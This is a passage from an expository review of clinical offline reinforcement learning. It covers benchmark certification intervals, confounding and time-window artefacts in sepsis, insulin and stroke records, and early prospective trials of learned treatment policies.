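By default, the software treats an unsupported action as the average of the supported actions in the same state. It also has a harsher option, in which any unsupported action kills the patient. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) compares the two rules. A policy that picks among the 25 actions at random has a value of 0.78 under the averaging rule and 0.01 under the death rule.

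The first figure is high because, under the averaging rule, choosing randomly among all 25 actions is the same as choosing randomly among the few that doctors commonly used, so the simulation no longer includes the dangerous choices. The second figure is low because 99 per cent of the random policy's patients receive an unsupported action at some point, and the rule used for that figure assumes that all of them die. Neither figure measures what random dosing would do to real patients.

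Alif and colleagues therefore report an interval for each policy. Suppose 60 of 100 patients receive only supported actions, and 50 of those 60 survive. The other 40 receive at least one unsupported action, and 32 of them survive under the averaging rule.

- The lower limit is 0.50, because at worst all 40 die. This is the value under the death rule, and it holds whatever the untried treatments really do.
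- The upper limit is 0.82 if untried treatments carry "no hidden benefit". This means that taking an unsupported action once, and then continuing with the policy, is no better than taking the average supported action.
- Without that assumption, the upper limit is 0.90, because all 40 might survive.

One policy is *certified* to beat another if its interval lies entirely above the other's. The table gives the intervals for five of the policies studied.

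| Policy | Lower limit | Upper limit, no hidden benefit | Upper limit, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only supported actions | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, supported actions only | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, all actions | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Doctors | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

The doctors' interval is wide because 48 per cent of their simulated patients receive an unsupported action at least once. Doctors sometimes have good reasons for an unusual dose, and the benchmark has too few examples to show how those patients fare. As a result, even the best policy the benchmark can identify is not certified to beat the doctors unless we assume no hidden benefit.

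Alif and colleagues then ran 20 learning methods on each of 50 simulated data sets and compared the resulting policies in pairs. Without the assumption, 53.5 per cent of the comparisons are certified, but nearly all of these are between two policies that use only supported actions, so the invented outcomes don't affect them. Among pairs in which at least one policy can take an unsupported action, 46.3 per cent are certified with the assumption and only 6.6 per cent without it.

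Many of the extra certificates depend on very small differences. For example, the table's restricted version of batch-constrained Q-learning is certified to be better than the other version by 0.2 percentage points of survival, so the ranking could reverse if the rare treatments were better than average by slightly more than that. Alif and colleagues measured how much of the largest possible hidden benefit each claim can withstand. Half of the claims that need the assumption fail at 9 per cent of that maximum or less.

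We cannot tell from the released data whether the assumption is true. It is reasonable if doctors avoid certain doses because those doses are harmful, but it fails if doctors are overlooking something useful. Researchers learn policies from records partly because they hope to find treatments that doctors underuse, and the assumption rules out finding them among actions with 20 records or fewer. The death rule is no more realistic, and the benchmark's designers reject it as artificial, but it is useful because it provides a limit that requires no medical judgment.

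### Wrong certificates

Alif and colleagues tested their method on an existing sepsis simulator with 606 states and eight actions, because they knew its true outcomes. They generated hospital records from the simulator and built benchmarks using the ICU-Sepsis recipe. When they kept the true probabilities for supported actions, all 152,237 certified claims were correct. Of these, 110,330 followed from the theorem alone, while the other 41,907 relied on the assumption of no hidden benefit. Those 41,907 were correct even when the simulated doctors rarely gave vasopressors that could have helped.

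The assumption can still cause serious errors. When the researchers built artificial decision problems in which the untried actions were better than the usual ones, 68 per cent of the claims that relied on the assumption were wrong.

A real benchmark also has to estimate the supported probabilities. When Alif and colleagues did this, 10.6 per cent of the certified claims on the sepsis simulator were wrong, as were 9.2 per cent on the artificial problems. On the sepsis simulator, most of these errors came from comparing two policies that used only supported actions. The intervals can't prevent such errors, because each policy's interval is a single value. In one setting with 2,000 simulated hospital stays, five methods appeared to beat a version of implicit Q-learning, but all 89 certified wins were false. The benchmark estimated the five methods' average values at between 0.444 and 0.453,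 but their true averages were between 0.364 and 0.422. The methods had chosen the actions whose estimates were too high, as the unpenalised learner did with its two lucky patients.

Alif and colleagues also tried adding proper confidence sets for the supported probabilities. These cover the true values, but with 2,000 to 10,000 hospital stays the intervals took up 94 per cent of the possible range on the sepsis simulator and all of it on the artificial problems, and they certified nothing. The bound was vacuous even though the process really is a finite table and every assumption holds. Resampling the hospital stays was a more useful compromise. It certified about half of all pairs, and 2.4 per cent of the certified claims were wrong, but it comes with no guarantee.

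Missing information in the state did more damage. When the researchers left diabetes out of the benchmark's records, although the simulated doctors could see which patients had it, 43.7 per cent of the certified claims were wrong, compared with 7.5 per cent when the state was complete. When they hid both diabetes and blood sugar, 9.8 per cent were wrong, so the error rate does not simply rise with the amount of missing information. ICU-Sepsis uses clustered states, and nobody knows the corresponding rate for real patients.

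### Which theorems did the sepsis papers use?

Papers on sepsis rarely cite a linear-MDP theorem. Citing one would not have helped Komorowski and colleagues, who used 750 states and 25 actions. The best tabular bound, from the section on horizons, requires about 34 million patients, and they had 17,083 admissions.

Komorowski and colleagues drew on the theory of high-confidence off-policy evaluation, and wrote that their selection method maximised the policy's "theoretical statistical safety". The strict version of that theory requires known behaviour probabilities and a bound calculated on data not used to choose the policy. They estimated the probabilities, used an approximate bootstrap interval, and selected the best of 500 policies on the same patients that supplied the bound. Testing the chosen policy on data from other hospitals removed the effect of luck in that selection, but the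 probabilities were still estimates, and very sick patients whose treatment differed from the policy's got no more weight than before. The paper acknowledges that both the estimate and its confidence interval may be biased.

*Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* relies on a different kind of theorem. It criticises earlier sepsis work for using deep networks whose convergence nobody understands, and instead uses algorithms with known convergence results. Convergence means that repeated updates settle on one answer, but that answer may not be good for patients, because the updates take the records and the chosen states as given. Policy iteration also converges, but if the estimated probabilities imply that the sickest patients do best without treatment, it will converge to the policy that leaves them untreated.

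## What if the records do not form the decision process that the theorem assumes?

An offline learner receives rows of the form (s, a, r, s′), where s is the state, a is the dose, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The theorems in earlier sections treat these rows as samples from a decision process. This requires s to describe the patient before anyone chose the dose and to include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. The reward r and the next state s′ must result from the dose. Hospitals don't store such rows, so researchers build them afterwards from time-stamped readings, pump settings and notes, and they can get the order or the contents wrong.

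Good features and ample coverage do not prevent such errors. Suppose half of the patients with low blood pressure are frail, which doctors can see at the bedside but the database does not record. A large dose restores steady pressure in 70 per cent of frail patients and 90 per cent of the others. A small dose restores it in 20 per cent of frail patients and 80 per cent of the others. Across all patients, the large dose would therefore succeed in 80 per cent and the small dose in 50 per cent, the same rates as for the two-state patient in the first section. But doctors give the large dose to nine in ten frail patients and only one in ten of the others. The records then show steady pressure restored in 72 per cent of patients given the large dose and 74 per cent of those given the small one.

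Even with unlimited records, a learner would give everyone the small dose, and the recovery rate would fall from 73 per cent under the doctors to 50 per cent. The conditions on features and data still appear to hold. The table has a cell for each dose, so it can represent any answer, and half the patients received each dose, so C is 2. Pessimism does not change the choice, because both doses have the same number of records and so receive the same penalty. Statisticians call this *confounding*, which means that something outside the recorded state affects both the treatment and the outcome.

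Sun and Tang partly address this problem by treating the patient's true state as hidden. They assume that their neural network's summary of past readings and doses is as informative as the whole history. Such a network could detect frailty if earlier readings reflected it, but it cannot infer a fact that nothing in the database reflects.

### A state measured after the dose

Gottesman and colleagues describe the state as all the relevant facts about a patient at a point in time. Most sepsis studies use a window instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), an early example, built its state from the mean or sum of each measurement over a four-hour window. It defined the action as the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose given in such a window. If the state and the action come from the same window, some readings in the state were taken after the dose.

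Vasopressors act within minutes, so a four-hour window can contain most of their effect. Suppose 200 patients begin a window with low pressure, and doctors give a large dose to half of them and a small dose to the other half. By the end of the window, the large dose has restored steady pressure in 80 patients and the small dose in 50. Of the patients who end the window with steady pressure, 90 per cent survive, compared with 60 per cent of those whose pressure is still low. The large dose therefore leads to 84 survivors and the small dose to 75. If researchers take the state from the end of the same window, the records look like this:

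| Recorded state | Dose | Patients | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Large | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Steady | Small | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Low | Large | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Low | Small | 50 | 30 (60%) |

Both doses have the same survival rate within each state, so the learner would estimate that the dose makes no difference, because the state already includes the dose's effect. The error can also reverse the ranking of the doses. If patients whose pressure stays low despite a large dose are unusually ill, and only half of them survive, the large dose looks worse than the small one among patients with low pressure (50 against 60 per cent). But overall, 82 of the 100 patients given the large dose survive, compared with 75 for the small dose. An average over the window mixes readings from before and after the dose, so it hides only part of the effect.

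At the bedside, the policy also receives a different kind of state from the one it was trained on. The average pressure between noon and four o'clock isn't available at noon, so a program that gives advice then has to use earlier readings.

*Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) examines this misalignment and its effects on sepsis policies. The remedy is to shift the actions by one step. If one window runs from t₀ to t₁ and the next from t₁ to t₂, the readings up to t₁ form the state and the doses between t₁ and t₂ form the action. Sun and Tang (the same Tang) used this alignment when they compared time steps, so states measured after the dose cannot explain their results.

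### Moving the window reverses other events

The shift keeps later readings out of the state, but it also assumes that doctors respond to what happened in the previous window, when often they respond to something in the current one. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a later release of the database behind most of the sepsis studies.

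Frost and colleagues looked for high blood sugar readings followed by an increase in insulin, and low readings followed by a decrease or a stop. They found 39,342 pairs of the first kind, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 of the second, with a median delay of 8 minutes. Under the shifted alignment, a pair keeps its true order only if a boundary between windows falls between the reading and the response. Otherwise the insulin appears to respond to the previous window, and the reading that prompted it appears to be its result. They found this reversal in more than 70 per cent of pairs. The share was high even with one-hour windows and rose with longer ones.

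This is about what one would expect from the delays. If the window boundaries fall at random, a reading and a response 14 minutes apart are in the same one-hour window 77 per cent of the time and the same four-hour window 94 per cent of the time.

Suppose a patient's blood sugar is a normal 7 mmol/L all morning and jumps to 15 at 13:00, and a nurse raises the insulin at 13:14. With windows from 8:00 to 12:00 and from 12:00 to 16:00, the shifted record pairs a state of 7 with more insulin and a next state of perhaps 12. Insulin lowers blood sugar, but in this record the extra insulin appears to come before the rise. A program that estimates treatment effects would learn that insulin is harmful, and one that imitates the staff would learn to raise insulin when blood sugar is normal, which could push it dangerously low.

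Pairing the state and action from the same window would keep the reading of 15 with the decision it prompted, but the state would then also include readings that the insulin had already lowered. When a cause and its effect fall in one window, averaging removes their order, so neither alignment can represent it. Shorter windows reduce both errors but lengthen the horizon H.

Averaging also hides emergencies. Readings of 3 and 9 mmol/L average to 6, which is normal, although 3 is low enough to need treatment. If staff adjust the insulin several times within a window, the record shows a single combined adjustment that nobody made. Frost and colleagues found both kinds of distortion in the insulin records.

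Schulam (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, had already described the bias from such windows as a form of confounding. In the example, the spike at one o'clock affected both the insulin and the later blood sugar, but the state does not record it. The spike is therefore a confounder, like unrecorded frailty, except that it was in the database before the researchers averaged it away.

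### A simulated trial of policies learned from windows

Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes to test, without risk to patients, whether these distortions matter for treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator as a substitute for animal studies. Of its 30 virtual patients, 18 supplied training data, six were used for tuning and six for the final test. Each treatment lasted up to 48 hours and ended early if blood sugar fell below 0.6 or rose above 33.3 mmol/L, both life-threatening levels.

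A simulated clinician generated the records. This was itself a reinforcement learning program, which the researchers stopped at 70 to 80 per cent of its best performance to leave room for improvement. It set the insulin rate and kept each setting for a random time between 10 minutes and two hours. Frost and colleagues then prepared the records in several ways:

- *raw* records kept the actual length of each decision;
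- *interpolated* records treated every ten minutes as a separate decision;
- *binned* records averaged the readings and doses over windows of two or four hours, with the shifted alignment.

Conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and an imitation program were each trained 50 times on each version of the records. On raw records, the two Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Performance fell with interpolated records, fell further with two-hour windows and was worst with four-hour windows. Every method trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60 per cent worse than the same method trained on raw records. When the imitation program learned from binned records, nearly all of its treatments ended early because of extreme blood sugar.

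The methods also discounted future rewards differently, but this is unlikely to explain the result. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward one day ahead kept 24 per cent of its value in the raw records, which have ten-minute steps, and 94 per cent in the four-hour windows. The trial scored undiscounted totals, so the difference should, if anything, have favoured the policies trained on windows.

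In the trial, all the binned records used the shifted alignment that *Off by a beat* recommends, and the policies still failed, so the shift is not sufficient when decisions are more frequent than windows. But Frost and colleagues did not train any policies on states and actions from the same window, and those policies might have done even worse.

The failure may be milder in sepsis. The simulated clinician made a decision every 65 minutes on average, or nearly four per four-hour window, and had access only to blood sugar, the insulin rate, the time of day and meals. Sepsis records contain dozens of readings, some of which might supply information that is lost when readings are averaged over a window. The simulated decisions also came at random times, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. Frost and colleagues tested only methods that learn values or actions directly, so the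 result may not apply to the AI Clinician, which built a table of transition probabilities.

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times and learning in a *semi-Markov decision process*, in which each decision has its own duration. If a decision lasts Δt time steps, the regression target becomes

r + γ^Δt · V(s′)

where r is the discounted reward collected during those steps. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, had made the case for this framework four years earlier, but few researchers have adopted it. Of 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had resampled their data into regular steps. These ranged, according to Frost and colleagues' table of the studies, from ten minutes for ventilation to six months for breast cancer screening. Only one study, on the blood thinner warfarin, modelled irregular decision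 times explicitly.

The framework is harder to apply to real records than to the simulator, which logs every decision. An infusion pump's history shows when a nurse changed the rate, but usually not when somebody checked the patient and decided to keep the rate the same. The analyst has to guess when those decisions took place, and guessing may reintroduce some of the errors.

### A reward that measures how ill the patient was

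Even with two well-defined decisions per patient, a policy can appear to improve on doctors because of what the reward contains. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found such a case in a South Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients. The main analysis covers the 44,894 patients who were admitted after guidelines changed in 2018 and whose condition three months later is on record. The policy chose among six treatments made up of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, once in the acute phase and again at discharge.

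The reward was based on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. Rhee divided the score by 6, made it negative, and added a penalty for death and a small bonus for a nearly full recovery. One version also penalised a marked worsening within the first 72 hours. With that version, the policy learned by conservative Q-learning scored 0.0101 higher than the doctors under fitted Q-evaluation (p = 0.0002). One point on the Rankin scale corresponds to 0.167 in the reward, so even if that estimate is right, the gain was only about 0.06 of a point.

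The Rankin score mostly reflects how severe the stroke was. A model that used only information from before treatment explained 70 per cent of the variation in the three-month score. A patient with a mild stroke who is expected to score 1 and does so receives a reward of −0.07, including the bonus of 0.1 for a nearly full recovery. A patient with a severe stroke who is expected to score 4 but scores 3 receives −0.50, although only this patient did better than expected. If doctors give one drug mainly to mild cases, a regression that fails to separate the drug's effect from the effect of severity will attribute those patients' better outcomes to the drug. Rhee calls this "reward-embedded confounding".

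The correction subtracts the predicted score from the actual one before computing the reward, which gives 0 for the mild case and +0.17 for the severe one. Rhee corrected the penalty for early worsening in the same way and repeated the test with scores after one year for 35,744 of the patients. A positive number in the table means the learned policy appeared to do better than the doctors.

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
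|---|---|---|
| Three-month score | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Three-month score and early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| The same, only the score corrected | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| The same, both corrected | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| One-year score | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| One-year score, corrected | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

This correction should not change which policy is best or the true gap between the policy and the doctors. The predicted score depends only on facts from before treatment, so subtracting it changes the true value of every policy by the same amount. But the estimated gap moved from +0.0133 to about zero, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong. The uncorrected one is more likely to be, because its regression had to separate the effects of severity from those of treatment. It may also have lacked the information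 to do so, since the prediction model used 743 features and the policy's state only 421.

The one-year comparison is easier to interpret than the three-month one. For the three-month score, the correction also removed the penalty for death and the bonus for recovery, so part of the change may come from a different definition of success. The estimate in the third row is also unstable. Correcting the score alone made the policy look worse than the doctors, and correcting the penalty too brought the estimate back above zero.

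The low p-value does not rule out a bias that affects all the estimates equally, because such a bias would make them agree as closely as a real benefit would. It was calculated from 15 estimates, made by dividing the same patients in five ways and using three random seeds for each division, so it shows only that the estimate hardly depends on the division or the seed.

Rhee also calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. It came to 18.37, which suggests a very robust finding. Rhee explains that E-values concern factors outside the data, whereas severity was in the data and entered through the reward. The calculation also gives reason for doubt, because it converts the gain into a relative risk by dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential. A gain of 0.06 points on a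 seven-point scale thus becomes a relative risk of about 9.4. Counting all 15 estimates as independent raises the E-value to 302 without changing the gain. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and that its result is probably too high.

The corrected estimates do not rule out a benefit from the policy. The interval for the fully corrected three-month reward still includes the first row's +0.0069. The prediction model was trained on treated patients, so subtracting its predictions may also remove some of the real treatment effect. In Rhee's simulations, about a quarter of the effect was lost this way. When only the standard score is corrected, allowing for this loss raises the estimate from +0.0033 to +0.0045, still under 3 per cent of a Rankin point. The result was similar in a simpler comparison of patients with and without statins, which involves no sequence of decisions.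 There, the correction removed 75 per cent of the apparent benefit but left a small remainder.

The study has other limits. Its patients came from large Korean hospitals that follow guidelines closely, which leaves little for a policy to improve. It excluded about 4,900 patients who had no three-month score, and their strokes were more severe on average. Rhee, the sole author, works for a medical AI company. The process was also barely sequential, because 98.3 per cent of the state's features were practically the same at both decisions. Of the seven that changed, six recorded the treatment, and the seventh, a severity score after 24 hours, was missing for about 80 per cent of patients. The study is therefore good evidence that a reward can produce a false gain, but weak evidence of how often this happens in longer treatments, such as three days of sepsis care.

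### Why held-out patients do not reveal these errors

The same program usually prepares the training records and the records held back for testing, so any error in the preparation appears in both sets. In the frailty example, importance sampling on a million new patients would estimate a recovery rate of 74 per cent for the small-dose policy and 73 per cent for the doctors. The policy would pass the test, although only half of the patients treated under it would recover.

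In the insulin trial, such a test could be checked directly against a simulator. Frost and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation to predict each policy's return, starting from virtual patients not used in training. For policies trained on windows, the predictions were 1.5 to 3 times the returns that the policies then achieved in the simulator. The evaluation was fitted to the same windows, with the same reversed events, so it gave high values to actions that only seemed to work. On raw and interpolated records, its predictions for the two Q-learning methods were reasonably accurate.

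Evaluating a policy with a separate method removes some errors, but not errors in a reward that both methods use. In the stroke study, the value that a policy's own Q-function assigned to it was 5 to 131 times larger than the fitted Q-evaluation estimate. Fitted Q-evaluation removed that exaggeration but still used the uncorrected reward. It therefore still showed a gain, which vanished when Rhee changed the reward.

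A better test changes how the data are prepared as well as which patients are used. Sun and Tang partly did this by scoring each policy on records with four window lengths, since a policy that relies on an artefact of four-hour windows may do badly on hourly ones. But in the insulin records, even hourly windows reversed the order of most pairs of events, so agreement between window lengths is not enough. The original time stamps would show which events had been reversed.

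If nobody recorded how frail the patients were, reprocessing the records cannot reveal it. A trial that assigned the large and small doses at random would still measure their effects correctly, because frail patients would be about equally common in both groups.

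## What happened when learned policies were tried on people?

As far as the published record shows, nobody has traced an injury to a reinforcement learning guarantee used outside its assumptions, but few learned policies have been tried on patients. In the review that accompanied their simulated diabetes trial, Frost and colleagues looked at 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that learned policies from existing data. Forty-five tested the policy only on past records, two used a simulator, and three ran prospective trials with a total of 36 patients.

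### Insulin doses in a Shanghai hospital

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained an insulin dosing system on the records of hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. One part of the system predicts how a patient's blood sugar will respond to insulin, and the other learns which doses to give by testing them against those predictions. A penalty during training pulls the doses towards the ones doctors gave. On test records, the system's doses differed from the doctors' by 1.1 units on average, so it stayed close to treatments the data covered.

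The team first tested the system on data from 40 past patients. Its doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. Doctors then reviewed its advice for 20 patients at the bedside and used the plans they accepted.

In the trial, 16 patients received the system's doses for up to five days. A physician reviewed the recommended doses twice a day and adopted 90.2 per cent of them. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24 hours. The share of time spent below 3.9 mmol/L stayed at just over 1 per cent, and no patient had severe low blood sugar.

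The trial had no control group, so it can't show that the system did better than doctors would have. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that clinicians who adjust insulin themselves lower average blood sugar by 2.5 mmol/L, the same reduction the system achieved. The safety result is also weak evidence, because even if the system caused severe low blood sugar in one patient in six, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of no cases among 16 patients.

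### Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

Some people with Parkinson's disease have an implant that sends electrical pulses of a fixed strength to the brain. Gao, Feng and colleagues trained policies to adjust the strength every two seconds (*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, 2023). The state was the last ten readings of a brain signal linked to symptoms, and the reward penalised a high signal and strong stimulation. Four patients came to the clinic once a month and tried two to four policies per visit, in supervised sessions of 5 to 20 minutes. The researchers retrained the policies between visits.

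They also controlled data collection. In early sessions, a program chose strengths at random between a safe minimum and a maximum set by the patient's clinician. The learned policies had the same maximum, so the data covered most of the strengths they could choose.

The policies used 20 to 55 per cent less stimulation energy than fixed pulses. Most comparisons of tremor, hand movement, brain signal and patient ratings showed no statistically significant difference, so Gao and colleagues call the policies "non-inferior". That conclusion is too strong for four patients and about 15 hours of learned stimulation, because a trial that small could easily miss a real loss of benefit. A proper non-inferiority test sets the largest acceptable loss in advance and checks that the confidence interval excludes any larger loss.

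A 20-minute session contains 600 decisions. With ten features, the LSVI-UCB bound would require 36 billion sessions to guarantee a loss of at most 10 per cent. The energy savings show that a policy can be useful with far less data than such a bound requires.

The trial also let the researchers check off-policy evaluation directly. For each patient, they predicted the total reward of six policies and compared the predictions with results from the clinic. A simulator learned from the patient's own data generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling did.

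### Training after prostate surgery

The third trial concerned men who leaked urine after prostate removal. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an app that recommends pelvic floor exercises, drinking times and intervals between toilet visits. The app chooses among small changes within preset limits, and clinicians review its recommendations when the model is uncertain or the case is complex.

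Sixteen men used the app for three months, and their median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four. Many would probably have improved without it, because this kind of incontinence typically lasts 3 to 12 months and 11 of the men had undergone surgery only one to three months earlier. The trial had no control group, and Fan and colleagues describe its results as exploratory.

The reward scored whether patients followed and completed their training, and it penalised abrupt changes in the plan. It did not include leaks, so even if the app did reduce them, the learning algorithm was not optimising for that. The researchers chose this reward for safety, because clinical outcomes were slow and varied widely between patients.

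### How a doctor's veto changes the policy

Letting doctors veto recommendations protects patients, but the trial then tests the policy and the doctors together. If each insulin patient received ten recommendations, and each had an independent 9.8 per cent chance of being rejected, only 36 per cent of patients would have followed the learned policy throughout. If the doctors rejected the most dangerous doses, the good safety record is partly due to them.

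Clinicians may also follow only part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) showed 24 intensive-care clinicians the AI Clinician's advice on recorded cases. The clinicians often accepted one part of the advice and changed or delayed another. The resulting treatment is a new policy, so theorems about the original policy and off-policy estimates of its value do not apply to it.

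### A rule for septic shock that awaits its trial

In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine and may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but trials provide little evidence on when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for this decision from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Every hour, the rule recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting. The researchers compared these recommendations with doctors' decisions in the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

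| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours from onset of shock to start | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score at start | 9 | 7 |

Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital than other patients, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 41 per cent of the other patients died, this ratio would mean that about 36 per cent of those whose treatment matched the rule died.

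The rule differs so much from current practice that records provide little evidence about it. It would start vasopressin in 8,884 patients, but doctors did so in only 3,186. So at least 5,698 patients, more than half of the total, did not receive the treatment the rule recommends. If the rule is fixed, the importance-sampling estimate of its value depends only on the remaining patients.

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critique on a website that reviews intensive-care studies, raises further problems. The learning method could choose actions that doctors had never taken in a given state, with no penalty for doing so. The result also depended on the reward. When the researchers gave equal weight to every component except death, the learned rule no longer scored better than the doctors. The original reward gave 1 point for each hour survived and −20 for death, so on those components alone a patient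 who left intensive care after 24 hours scored the same as one who died there after 44. The critique's author also worked on the review by Frost and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent.

The Bottom Line reports an E-value of only 1.46, so a modest unrecorded difference between patients could explain the whole association. For example, the data did not include the source of infection, which could affect both treatment and death.

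Randomised trials suggest a smaller benefit from vasopressin than OVISS does. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on interpreting such studies, cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (95 per cent interval 0.87 to 1.04). The OVISS odds ratio corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.88, just inside that interval. The guide advises caution but adds that earlier trials may have given vasopressin to the wrong patients or at the wrong time, in which case a better rule could help.

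No trial of the learned rule appears to have been published by December 2026. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reported that the researchers planned to use the model in real clinical settings. Two other trials address the timing of vasopressin:

- Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, describe a randomised trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital switches monthly between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min and starting it at 0.4. Enrolment began in February 2024, a year before OVISS appeared.
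- Find Trial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* lists a trial in an intensive-care unit at the Cleveland Clinic.

These trials can show whether earlier vasopressin saves lives on average, but not whether the learned rule picks the right moment for each patient. Picking that moment is the reason for learning a rule from 14 hourly measurements instead of using a single threshold.

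### Teaching policies and real students

Education researchers have tested more learned policies on people than medical researchers have, because a poor choice of exercise does less harm than a wrong dose. Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill reviewed the education experiments in *Where's the Reward?* (2019). In more than half of the studies, policies from reinforcement learning significantly outperformed the alternatives. The most successful policies incorporated knowledge from psychology about how people learn.

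Other policies failed even though they were predicted to succeed. In one of the reviewers' own experiments, a model of student learning predicted that a new order for fractions exercises would clearly raise test scores. But students who used it did not score significantly better than those taught in the standard order. The researchers had optimised the policy on the same student model that predicted its success, so errors in the model could have made the policy look better than it was. They later recommended testing each policy on several different student models before trying it in a classroom.

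### Health apps designed for a wrong model

Some health apps learn while people use them. The designers of two such apps chose linear models for simplicity and added safeguards in case the models were wrong. The walking app HeartSteps decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion. Its algorithm, described by Liao, Greenewald and colleagues in *Personalized HeartSteps* (2020), uses a technique called *action centring*. In simplified form, it fits the model

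reward = baseline(s) + (a − p) × effect(s)

where a is 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if it does not, and p is the probability with which the app chose to send one.

Suppose people walk 1,000 steps after a decision on dry days and 200 on wet days, and a suggestion adds 100 steps in either case. Half the days are dry, and the app sends suggestions with probability p, which is 0.8 on dry days and 0.2 on wet ones. If the baseline wrongly ignores the weather, an ordinary regression compares an average of 940 steps with a suggestion to 360 without, and estimates an effect of 580 steps. Replacing the suggestion indicator a with a − p gives the correct estimate of 100, because a − p averages zero in both kinds of weather and errors in the baseline therefore cancel out.

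Action centring requires known probabilities of sending a suggestion, which the app can log. It protects only against a wrong baseline, so the algorithm can still send suggestions at the wrong times if their effect varies in a way that the features cannot express.

Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, uses the same technique. Trella, Zhang and colleagues describe its other safeguards in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024). The probability of sending a message always stays between 0.2 and 0.8. No action becomes rare, so an analyst who later evaluates another policy for a single decision never needs a weight above 5. However, the app sends even a very helpful message at most 80 per cent of the time. The algorithm also treats each decision separately and does not estimate effects over a long horizon. Instead,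 the reward includes a penalty for messages that might make users less responsive later.

### Cooling systems

Learned controllers have had at least one documented success in industry. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers at DeepMind and Google reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in live tests at two commercial sites. This shows that a learned controller can work outside a simulator, but it doesn't test what happens when a guarantee is used outside its assumptions. Companies also have little reason to publish their failures.

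### Why harm would be hard to trace

The three patient trials relied on staged testing, limits on the policy's actions and clinical supervision. None justified its policy with a bound on how far that policy could fall short of the best one, so the trials provide almost no evidence about what happens when someone trusts a bound whose conditions fail.

Even serious harm could go unnoticed in patients who are already very ill. Suppose a hospital treats 500 people with septic shock a year, and a learned rule raises their death rate from 40 to 42 per cent. Ten more people would die each year, but their deaths would look like the other 200. A randomised trial would need about 9,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. To link the extra deaths to a misapplied guarantee, an investigator would also need to know that the hospital had relied on a theorem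 and which of the theorem's assumptions had failed.

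## Can the assumptions be checked, and what is left when they fail?

Anyone can measure the error rate of a finished image classifier by running it on new labelled images, whatever method produced it. Jiang and Xie explain that reinforcement learning has no equally easy test. Importance sampling comes closest, but the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. Analysts who want to rely on a bound therefore have to check its assumptions, and Steier proposes three checks: a residual test for the features, a gate for the data's coverage and a certificate for the learned policy. However, perfect features can fail the residual test, and a policy that would nearly double the death rate can pass the coverage gate.

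### The residual test

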